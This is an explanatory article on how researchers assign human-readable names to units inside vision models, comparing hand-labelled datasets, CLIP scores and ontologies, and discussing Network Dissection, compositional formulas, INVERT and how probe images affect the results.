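# Naming the concepts inside vision models with CLIP, ontologies and hand-labelled concept sets

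## What it means to name a concept inside a vision model

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes an output from it, such as the class "street" or "kitchen". In between, the network computes many layers of intermediate numbers, and the people who train it do not choose what these numbers stand for. Some of them still correspond to things that people have words for. For example, one number may be high when a photograph shows a tree and low otherwise, even though no training label mentioned trees. Naming a concept inside a vision model means giving such a number a word or short phrase that describes the images that make it high. Researchers also call this task neuron identification or neuron explanation. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

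In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, including streets, highways and bedrooms, and then looked for names for its neurons. They passed 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the output of each of the 64 neurons in one late layer. For neuron 1, they compared the photographs that activated it most strongly with those that barely activated it, and searched for a term that fitted the first group but not the second. The search returned "cross_walk". To check the name, they looked up that keyword on Google Images and ran the results through the network. Neuron 1 activated for 165 of the 186 pictures (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the pictures they had found under other keywords.

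### Units, activations and probe images

A unit is any part of a network that gives one number per image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines it as any scalar function of the network's input. A neuron is a unit, and so is a weighted sum of neurons, which amounts to a direction in activation space. Another example is a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active parts. A channel of a convolutional network gives a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image, so researchers usually reduce the grid to its average or maximum.

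A unit's activation on an image is the number it outputs for that image. Neuron 1 had an average activation of 4.17 on 47 further crosswalk pictures that Dalal and colleagues had held back. On the pictures for other keywords, its average activation was 0.67 and its median was zero.

Probe images are the images a researcher shows to the network to record its activations. They need not come from the network's training data. The concept vocabulary is the list of candidate names, which may hold a dozen medical findings or every common word in English.

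### Naming as a comparison of two vectors

If the probe images are numbered from 1 to n, the unit's activations on them form a vector a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), with one entry per image. A concept gives a second vector over the same images, c = (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where cᵢ is 1 if image i shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The entries of c can also lie between 0 and 1, for example when they record the fraction of human raters who saw a crosswalk in the image, or a model's estimated probability that there is one.

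Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six probe images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit is active on the first three images and inactive on the others, so its vector, rounded to zeros and ones, is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which leaves out the cat. The vector for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which includes three images on which the unit is inactive. The vector for "pet" matches the unit's in all six places, so the unit is named "pet".

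Real vectors never agree so neatly, and the researcher has to choose a measure of similarity between them. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the general rule as

name = the concept c in the vocabulary C for which sim(a, c) is largest,

and show that most published methods fit it, differing in how they measure similarity and where they get c. They describe naming as roughly the inverse of machine learning. Training starts from a human concept and searches for a network function that matches it, whereas naming starts from a network function and searches for the human concept.

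A weakness of the rule is that it names every unit, even one that follows nothing a person would recognise, because there is always a largest value. The chosen name is only the best of the available words, judged on the images at hand. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit, in a network that recognises places, that the algorithm named "crosswalk" and a person labelled "horizontal lines". The painted bars of a crosswalk often are horizontal lines, so the two descriptions give the same vector on many photographs. Telling them apart requires probe images that show one without the other, such as a window blind, and a vocabulary that contains both phrases.

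### Where the concept vectors come from

Computing the activation vector takes one pass of the probe images through the network. The concept vectors are harder to obtain, and researchers get them from hand labels, CLIP or an ontology. For hand labels, people mark which concepts appear in each probe image, sometimes pixel by pixel, as in Broden, the dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection. CLIP, a separate model, scores how well every image fits every word, and these scores replace the human labels. An ontology, a curated hierarchy of classes, links the objects tagged in each image to a much larger set of related names.

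Hand labels are the easiest to understand but take the most work to extend. If a unit responds to something absent from the Broden dataset, none of the dataset's labels will match it well. As Oikarinen and Weng pointed out in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), somebody has to label pixels for each concept added. CLIP and ontologies make it easier to add concepts, in different ways.

### How CLIP scores a word

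CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet together with the texts that accompanied them. It consists of two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Such a vector is an embedding. CLIP compares two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

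cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

At the start of training these similarities mean nothing. The training procedure takes 32,768 image-text pairs at a time. Matching every image with every text gives about 1.07 billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. The procedure adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the other combinations. The loss averages the error in picking the right text for each image and the error in picking the right image for each text, with 32,768 options each time. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict each image's caption word for word, but that model learned to recognise objects far more slowly, because predicting the exact words is harder than picking out the right text as a whole.

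Once the encoders are trained, scoring a new concept takes no further training. The CLIP score of a photograph for "crosswalk" is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the photograph and the embedding of the phrase "A photo of a crosswalk." The text encoder accepts any string, so the same method works for "kerb", "zebra" or "curly dense coat", even if no labelled dataset exists for them. The scores of all the probe images for one word form that word's concept vector. CLIP-Dissect, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, computes these vectors for 20,000 common English words and uses them to pick its names. Labels that a model supplies in place of human annotation are called surrogate labels. Nobody has to mark crosswalks in the probe images, though human judgement still enters through the people who wrote CLIP's training texts.

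Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, by taking the class name with the highest score as its answer for each image. It got 76.2% right, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. A word alone can be ambiguous, as with "crane", which in ImageNet can be a bird or a machine. Single words were also rare among the training texts, which is one reason for putting the word in the template "A photo of a …". That template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. CLIP did badly on satellite images, tumours in lymph-node tissue and counting objects, so its scores for "crosswalk" are more trustworthy for street photographs than for aerial ones. Because training only ranked texts and images against one another, a score of, say, 0.27 is meaningful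 only in comparison with the scores of other words or images.

### What an ontology adds

Unlike a plain word list, an ontology records that a crosswalk and a zebra crossing are related. *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2009) defines an ontology in computer science as a set of building blocks for modelling a domain of knowledge, typically classes, their attributes and the relations between their members. The most important relation for naming units is "is a". A taxonomy is the simplest kind of ontology and contains only classes arranged by this relation.

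The *crosswalk* entry in HyperDic, an online dictionary that arranges words from broader to narrower, lists a zebra crossing as a kind of crosswalk and a crosswalk as a kind of path. Every zebra crossing is therefore also a path, though some paths, such as garden paths, are not crosswalks. In the concept vectors, any image with a 1 for "zebra crossing" must also have a 1 for "crosswalk" and "path", even if the person who tagged it wrote only "zebra crossing". Someone naming a unit can then look for the level that fits best. If striped and unstriped crossings both activate the unit but forest tracks do not, "crosswalk" is the right name.

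The classes of an ontology do not always mean what a reader expects. The entry for "crosswalk" in Open English Wordnet, a public database of English words and their senses, covers any path for crossing something, even a railway. An ontology also contains no information about particular photographs, so a person or a program still has to tag the images. Dalal and colleagues used tags that people had already added to photographs, such as "door", and linked each tag to the class with exactly the same name in a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. Their method, Concept Induction, reasons over that hierarchy to find a class that covers the activating images and excludes the others.

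### What a name asserts

Labelling a neuron "crosswalk" can mean that the neuron correlates with crosswalks, that it encodes them, or that the network's prediction depends on the neuron. These claims need different evidence.

Correlation means that, over some set of images, the activation tends to be higher when the concept is present. The comparison of 88.7% with 28.9% shows this for neuron 1, at least on the kind of pictures that Google returns. But crosswalks usually appear with asphalt, kerbs and traffic lights, so a unit that responded to road scenes in general could produce similar figures. Dalal and colleagues looked at the pictures without crosswalks that activated the neuron and suspected that other road elements were responsible. The neuron also activated on 48% of the pictures they had found under "bushes, bush". In a collection where crosswalks are rare, most of the images that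 activate neuron 1 would not contain one.

A unit encodes a concept when the concept itself, rather than the things that usually appear with it, sets the activation. Observation alone can hardly establish this, because those things are in nearly every ordinary photograph of the concept, so researchers have to change the images. In *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to help name units, an image generator removed the volcano from a photograph, and the activation of a unit named "volcano" fell to near zero. That is much better evidence than a correlation, although an edit may remove more than the named object. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead generated new pictures from the name. For one neuron, the images with the highest activations had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of curly coats activated the neuron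 at a rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for beards. A name is faithful if it correctly describes what the unit encodes on the images for which people actually use the model.

Dependence concerns how a unit's activation affects the network's output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested it in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced chosen units to output zero and measured how well the network still told ski resorts from all other scenes. Silencing four of the 512 units in one layer, matched to snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Silencing the 20 most important units cut it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed.

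So the network relied on those units to recognise ski resorts. But switching off a unit has the same effect whatever one calls it, so the experiment does not prove that "snow" is the right word for any of them. Ji and colleagues make this objection to using ablation, or switching off parts of a network, to test names. A name could also be right even if ablation had no effect, since a unit could encode crosswalks perfectly while the later layers gave it no weight.

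The claim that matters depends on how the name will be used. Bau and colleagues used named units to study adversarial attacks, small changes to an image that make a classifier go wrong, and found that the attacks acted on the units most important to the class. They also edited pictures with an image generator by switching units on and off, a use for which the units' effect on the output matters. Silencing 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree area from generated scenes of churches.

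A more common motive for naming concepts is to find spurious cues, features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no real bearing on it. A wrong name does harm here. Yan and colleagues imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays by relying on a unit named "lung opacity", when the unit actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. The correlation may be genuine, but a clinician who trusted the name would mistake a shortcut for a medical finding.

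## Choosing the probe images and the candidate names

The mistaken name "lung opacity" may come from a vocabulary with no phrase for the hospital's markings, or from probe X-rays in which the markings always accompany lung opacity. Both the vocabulary and the probe images are chosen before anyone looks at a unit. A hand-labelled dataset supplies images and names together, because its labels belong to particular images, whereas CLIP lets the researcher choose them separately.

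### Hand-labelled sets

*Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of about 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes. A single expert outlined and named the objects in all of them, keeping a dictionary of names and adding to it whenever something new appeared. The dictionary grew to 3,169 names, 476 of them for parts of objects. Some parts belong to other parts. For example, a rim is part of a wheel, which is part of a car.

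Even a careful person names some things differently the second time. Six months later the expert annotator labelled 61 of the images again, and 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The name had changed on 6.0% of the pixels, for example from "car" to "truck" or from "palm tree" to "tree". Two outside annotators disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels, partly because they left many objects out. Inconsistent labels lower the scores of correct names. For example, a unit that responds only to palm trees will match "palm tree" badly if half the palms are labelled "tree".

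Broden combines ADE20K with four other datasets and adds textures, materials and colours, giving 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, dropped positional words such as "left", and excluded 29 names as too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only concepts shown in at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts towards "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is uneven, with an average of 59,250 images per colour, 491 per object and 38 per scene. Broden also lacks ImageNet's class names, many of which are breeds and species.

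### Common English words

CLIP-Dissect takes its 20,000 candidate names from a public GitHub list of common words, some of which don't name anything visible. When Yan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet classifier, the names it returned included "fostering" and "bibliographic". The list also has separate entries for synonyms. Dalal and colleagues consider such a list too coarse for gene studies or medical diagnosis. Adding a technical term takes seconds, but it only helps if CLIP can recognise what the term refers to. Oikarinen and Weng expect difficulties with astronomical images, for example.

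### WordNet and ConceptNet

WordNet is a database, maintained by linguists and lexicographers, that groups English words with the same meaning into entries and arranges the entries from general to specific. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) counts more than 100,000 classes in it. ImageNet supplies photographs for some of these classes and ADE20K for others. *Open Vocabulary Scene Parsing* (2017) explains how crowd workers linked ADE20K's names to WordNet. If a name had several senses, the workers looked at a photograph and picked the definition that fitted. They searched for the closest entry when WordNet had none under that name.

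ConceptNet is larger and looser, with over 200,000 concepts and more than 30 relations, including "is a", "part of" and "used for". Its material comes from volunteers, games and existing resources. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (2023) lists WordNet and Wikipedia among those resources. In *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) recommend ConceptNet for the everyday properties of a known class and WordNet for moving between broader and narrower terms. They first had to remove duplicates and phrases longer than three words from ConceptNet's output.

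Tětková and colleagues took photographs for their concepts from Wikimedia Commons, the media archive behind Wikipedia. They looked up each concept by its identifier in Wikidata, a public database with separate entries for apple the fruit and Apple the company. This gave them 31,158 pictures of cats, compared with 1,080 in Pascal VOC, a standard labelled dataset.

### Wikipedia's categories

Concept Induction uses Wikipedia's category system as its hierarchy. Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*, extracted 1,901,708 categories in about an hour. The raw system contains loops. For example, "1949 establishments in Asia" and "1949 establishments in India" each appear as the broader category of the other. Breaking the loops left 1,860,342 classes.

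Wikipedia's editors group articles by topic, and *On Type-Aware Entity Retrieval* (2017) points out that the result is not a well-defined "is a" hierarchy. For example, "Tax" comes under "Government finances", "Sound" comes under "Consciousness", and "Fish" has 114 direct parents. Sarker and colleagues used both this hierarchy and SUMO, an ontology of 4,558 concepts written by specialists, to find descriptions that separate one kind of ADE20K scene from another. The descriptions based on Wikipedia's categories still classified more images correctly than those based on SUMO in four of the five tests, and the same number in the other.

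Two million classes sounds like more than it is, since a category with no tagged object beneath it matches no photograph at all.

### Lists from a language model

A researcher can also ask a language model for candidate names. Tětková and colleagues describe an early example, the label-free concept bottleneck model, which took its concepts from GPT-3. They object that such answers are unreliable and change from one run to the next. Dalal and colleagues object that the source of the names is itself a black box. Some of this criticism is dated, since GPT-3 is from 2020, and saving the list avoids the variation between runs. It is still hard to find out why a name is on the list or what is missing from it.

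| Vocabulary | Labelled images | Relations between names | Adding a specialist name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, Broden | Included | Parts of objects (ADE20K) | Collect images and outline the concept in each |
| 20,000 common words | None; CLIP supplies scores | None | Type it in, then check that CLIP recognises it |
| WordNet | For some entries, through ImageNet and ADE20K | Synonyms, broader and narrower terms | Place it in the hierarchy and find images |
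| ConceptNet | None | More than 30 kinds | As for WordNet, or switch to a specialist resource such as PharmaKG |
| Wikipedia categories | Through ADE20K's tags only | Broader and narrower topics | Often present already; tag images with it |
| Language model's list | None; CLIP or people supply labels | None unless requested | Ask for it and have an expert check it |

### The same network with different probe images

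In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network twice, changing only the labelled photographs. They used 19,733 images from ADE20K and then 10,103 from Pascal, both parts of Broden. For each of the 365 kinds of scene the network sorts pictures into, they fitted a weighted sum of concept labels to predict the network's output. The concepts with the largest weights for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

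The names of single units also changed. Of 123 units that Network Dissection could name on both datasets, about half got very different names (the paper gives 60 in one place and 69 in another). Unit 239, for example, was "pool table" on ADE20K and "horse" on Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units passed the usual threshold for both names, which suggests that few of them were given two names because they respond to two things.

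Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to find the direction in activation space that best separates images with a concept from images without it. For 32 concepts, the directions learned from ADE20K and Pascal had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles, even though each classifier worked well on its own dataset. This is probably because the photographs differ so much. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, and Pascal's bedroom images are often close views of a person or an animal on a bed.

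Newer models show a milder version of this. Tětková and colleagues compared directions learned from Wikimedia and Pascal pictures in models trained on ImageNet, and found cosine similarities of 0.15 to 0.35, or 0.2 to 0.5 after fine-tuning. When they changed only the images without the concept, the similarities were 0.7 to 0.85. CLIP-Dissect also depends on the probe images. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the right name is known, with the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary. It named 95.0% of the units correctly with ImageNet photographs, 70.5% with Broden's and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs, so hand labels could not have identified a breed, but CLIP-Dissect still found the correct one for 46 of 118 dog units because CLIP's scores also reflect partial resemblance.

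In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the work of Dalal and colleagues with the SUN2012 dataset in place of ADE20K. They confirmed names for 32 of 64 neurons, compared with 19 before. They also used a different network and replaced conference rooms with snowy mountains among the ten scenes it had to recognise, and six of the 32 neurons got the name "snowy mountain". The increase may therefore not be due to the new probe images alone.

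### How many probe images

Yan and colleagues worked out how far a measured score can stray from its true value when the probe images are a random sample. Take accuracy as the score, meaning the fraction of images on which unit and concept agree once both are rounded to 0 or 1. For n images and a vocabulary of |C| names, with probability at least 1 − δ, no name's measured accuracy is off by more than

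√( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.023 for Broden's 1,197 names and 0.030 for two million names, so a bigger vocabulary adds little error of this kind. Rare concepts add far more when the score is AUROC, the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. The bound for AUROC is the earlier bound divided by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of images that show the concept. With Broden's vocabulary, the AUROC bound for dogs is 0.07 if they are as common as in Pascal and 0.33 if they are as rare as in ADE20K, which is too wide to rank names by.

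The formula assumes that the probe images come from the same population as the images of interest. The Pascal photographs did not, so adding more of them would not have produced an ice rink.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the class "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this, and trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a standard network. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted for how rare each one is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of the concepts that mattered most in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

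They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because a whole network was trained on the scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier and sometimes little more than ten positive examples. A low score may therefore mean that there are too few labels, and the network may recognize screen doors well. In either case, the dataset is a poor basis for claiming that the network uses them.

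### How many names a person can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested explanations on 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones that were present. The explanation's weights were then used to turn the ticks into a prediction of which of four scenes the network had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts, and guessed which scene the network had chosen.

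| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

The lead of eight concepts over plain examples means little, because the spreads are so wide and most groups had 25 people. The researchers had picked photographs for which correct ticks always gave the right answer, so the errors came from people failing to see what was in the picture. When people were asked how many concepts they would want, given how often each explanation was right, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64.

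Ramaswamy and colleagues derive a limit of 32 concepts, which applies to a single explanation that the reader has to take in whole. A vocabulary for naming units can be much larger, even 20,000 words, because the reader sees only one name per unit.

### Making the choice

The best probe images to start with are usually a held-out part of the network's training data, or photographs much like it. Broden and ADE20K have the advantage of existing labels, and it is possible to check whether they suit a given network. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their scene classifier on the probe images to match the network's original predictions. The retrained classifier reproduced 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20K was the better choice, though far from perfect. Images that show a suspected cue without the things that usually appear with it are also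 worth adding, even if they are untypical.

The choice of candidate names depends more on the subject. For street scenes and interiors, hand labels give names that anyone can check against the pictures. When Yan and colleagues randomly redrew the probe images 100 times, the names from Network Dissection, which uses hand labels, also changed less than CLIP-Dissect's. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that labelled data can reveal only concepts someone was already looking for. An open word list is better for a first look at an unfamiliar network, and longer lists did better in Oikarinen and Weng's tests. WordNet is worth the extra work for finding out how general a unit is.

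In a specialist field, a short list from an expert may be enough. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina et al., 2025) used a skin-lesion dataset with hand labels for seven dermatological concepts, and used CLIP for pictures of foxes and huskies that had no concept labels. A language model can draft a longer list for the expert to prune. The list should include both the medical findings its writer hopes to see and the shortcuts the network might be using, such as rulers, watermarks and hospital markings.

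## Matching units to a hand-labelled concept set

Once people have outlined the concepts in the probe images, a unit can be named by counting the pixels where its activity overlaps each concept. Bau and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 with Network Dissection, which treats each channel of a convolutional network as if it outlined one kind of thing. If the areas where a channel is most active match the areas people outlined as lamps, the channel is named "lamp".

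### Network Dissection step by step

1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation map, the grid of numbers it gives for that image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these numbers exceed, counting all positions in all images together. Each channel has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the human-drawn masks, filling in the values between grid points by bilinear interpolation, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
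4. Compare the marked pixels with the mask of each Broden concept.
5. Give the channel the name of the best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. Otherwise leave it unnamed.

The score in step 4 is intersection over union,

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where M(x) is the set of pixels in image x that the channel marks, L(x) is the set that people labelled with the concept, and both sums run over the images. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as the concept, such as "material". An image in which nobody labelled materials therefore can't count against "wood".

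Suppose the probe images contain 1 billion pixels. The channel marks about 0.5% of them, or 5 million, and people have labelled 5 million as "lamp". If 400,000 pixels are in both sets, the union has 5,000,000 + 5,000,000 − 400,000 = 9,600,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.042. The channel counts as a lamp detector, although 92% of the pixels it marks are not on lamps and it misses 92% of the lamp pixels. Still, the overlap is far more than chance would produce, since two unrelated sets of this size would share only about 25,000 pixels.

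The fixed 0.5% also limits which concepts a unit can be named after. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, as "sky" or "wall" might in some collections, can't reach 0.04 even if every marked pixel lies on it. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of all pixels can't reach 0.04 either.

A channel can detect a concept well despite a low overlap score (IoU), partly because activation maps are coarse and a channel may respond to only part of an object. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues found a channel with an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane" in a network trained on scenes. They used its highest activation in each image to separate the airplanes in ImageNet from other objects, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

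### What the original experiments found

Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether each name described most of the highlighted patches in 15 images. They tested only channels for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's names and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the names and 82% of the human descriptions. Early layers respond mostly to colours and simple textures, and Broden includes too few of these concepts to describe those layers well.

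Another experiment tested whether single channels are easier to name than random mixtures of channels. If concepts were spread evenly over all directions in activation space, the two would be equally easy to name. The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them but loses no information. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So the network's own channels are easier to name than random mixtures, at least in AlexNet.

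Networks trained on scenes had more named concepts than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, understandably, since it never received colour as input. The number of named channels depends on the 0.04 cut-off, but Bau and colleagues report that the networks ranked in the same order at other cut-offs.

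### Names with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each channel one label, even when the channel responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows logical formulas as names and still scores them by IoU. The mask for "water OR river" contains the pixels with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" uses a beam search because its 1,105 concepts give about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three different concepts. The search starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept and operator, keeps the ten best results and repeats. The paper applies it to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, with little improvement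 beyond that.

Some longer names corrected misleading short ones. Network Dissection named unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, also includes baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 31%, called polysemantic units, responded to at least some unrelated things.

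Longer formulas also make it easier to get a higher score without a better description. The best score can never fall when the maximum length increases, because the shorter formulas are still available. Adding a new, non-overlapping concept with OR raises the IoU whenever

(new pixels the unit marks) / (new pixels it does not mark) > current IoU.

At an IoU of 0.05, a concept can join the formula if the unit marks at least one in 20 of the concept's pixels, about ten times its average rate of one in 200. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. They recommend also reporting other measures, such as the fraction of the unit's active pixels that the formula covers.

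Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it never revisits an early choice. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search guaranteed to find the highest IoU among formulas of a given length. They compared it with beam search on three scene classifiers, using Broden's overlapping labels. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of units in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. Its average IoU for these units was only slightly lower, for example 0.073 instead of 0.077 in ResNet, so formulas with similar scores can give a unit different names. The exact search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search, while faster versions of beam search took about two minutes.

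Their comparison also revealed clauses that the data don't support. Beam search named one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the exclusion applied only to flowers. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and is less misleading. Counting the images that contain both concepts helps show whether the data support a NOT clause.

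### INVERT: labels for whole images

Drawing masks is slow, and masks can't be compared with a unit that outputs only one number per image. INVERT, introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023), needs only a list of the concepts in each image. It usually takes a channel's average activation and scores each concept by AUROC, which compares every image that shows the concept with every image that doesn't. The score is the fraction of these pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which makes about 2.5 million pairs per class. Bykov and colleagues also added 473 broader categories from WordNet, such as "truck", and used a beam search to combine concepts into logical formulas.

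Without a minimum size, INVERT tends to pick a single narrow class, because 50 similar images are easier to separate from the rest than a varied group is. The user can therefore set a minimum fraction of images that the name must cover. For one ResNet unit, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the images and scored 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, the name broadened to public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the score fell to 0.82. Both names describe the unit, and the right choice depends on whether the reader wants to know its strongest response or its general tendency.

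INVERT also gives a p-value, from a standard test of whether activations differ between images with and without the concept. The p-value is useful for checking a name proposed in advance, but it is weak evidence for a name INVERT picked as the best of 1,473, since about 74 of those names would pass at the 5% level even for a unit unrelated to any of them.

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output units of three ImageNet classifiers, where each unit's correct name is known. It named 73.2% to 86.9% of the units correctly, compared with 19.1% to 19.7% for Network Dissection. The test put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it had to use rectangular boxes as masks and units with no activation map. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have maps, the methods were much closer, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one and 95.2% each on the other.

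### Replacing the human masks with a segmentation model

In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced human masks with a segmentation model, a network that assigns a label to each pixel. They used 1,825 concepts and a threshold at the top 1% of activations. The model was trained on images that people had labelled, but it could then label others, so the researchers could name units in an image generator, whose pictures nobody had outlined. The model could still apply only the labels it was trained on.

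Open-vocabulary segmentation models remove that restriction. They build on image-text models such as CLIP and look for whatever words the user types in. In November 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used them to produce compositional names:

1. The user writes lists of concepts, with a separate list for each level of detail, such as species, body parts and coloured body parts.
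2. For each list, a segmentation model called CAT-Seg gives every pixel of every probe image the most likely concept on the list.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, since the top 0.5% gives only a partial picture of the unit.
4. A beam search finds the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU for each range.
5. The user looks at the results, adds or removes concepts, and runs the affected lists again.

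To find out how changing the masks affects the results, they named the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier twice, first with ADE20K's human masks and then with CAT-Seg's masks for the same images and concepts.

| Activation range | Average IoU, human masks | Average IoU, CAT-Seg masks | Concepts shared by the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
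| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The researchers conclude that the model's masks cause no significant loss of quality. The scores alone can't establish this, because each one measures overlap with the method's own masks and so goes up if CAT-Seg and the scene classifier confuse the same objects. The last column is more informative. Agreement there is lowest in the highest range, which is usually the one people want to name. The high agreement in the lowest ranges means little, since many units there get the same uninformative formula.

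Some of the disagreements are harmless, such as "CD player" in one name and "video player" in the other. Others are mistakes by the segmenter, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. CAT-Seg also has to assign every pixel to a concept on the list. If an object is missing from the list, its pixels go to another concept, whose mask is then wrong for every unit. If a list contains both "cat" and "animal", the segmenter has to choose arbitrarily between two correct labels, so each level of detail needs its own list. La Rosa and Gilpin added "background" and "other" to the lists for their bird experiment and discarded those masks, but this helps only if the segmenter has learned to use such labels. Patterns and other abstract concepts remain difficult because these models learn mainly from objects.

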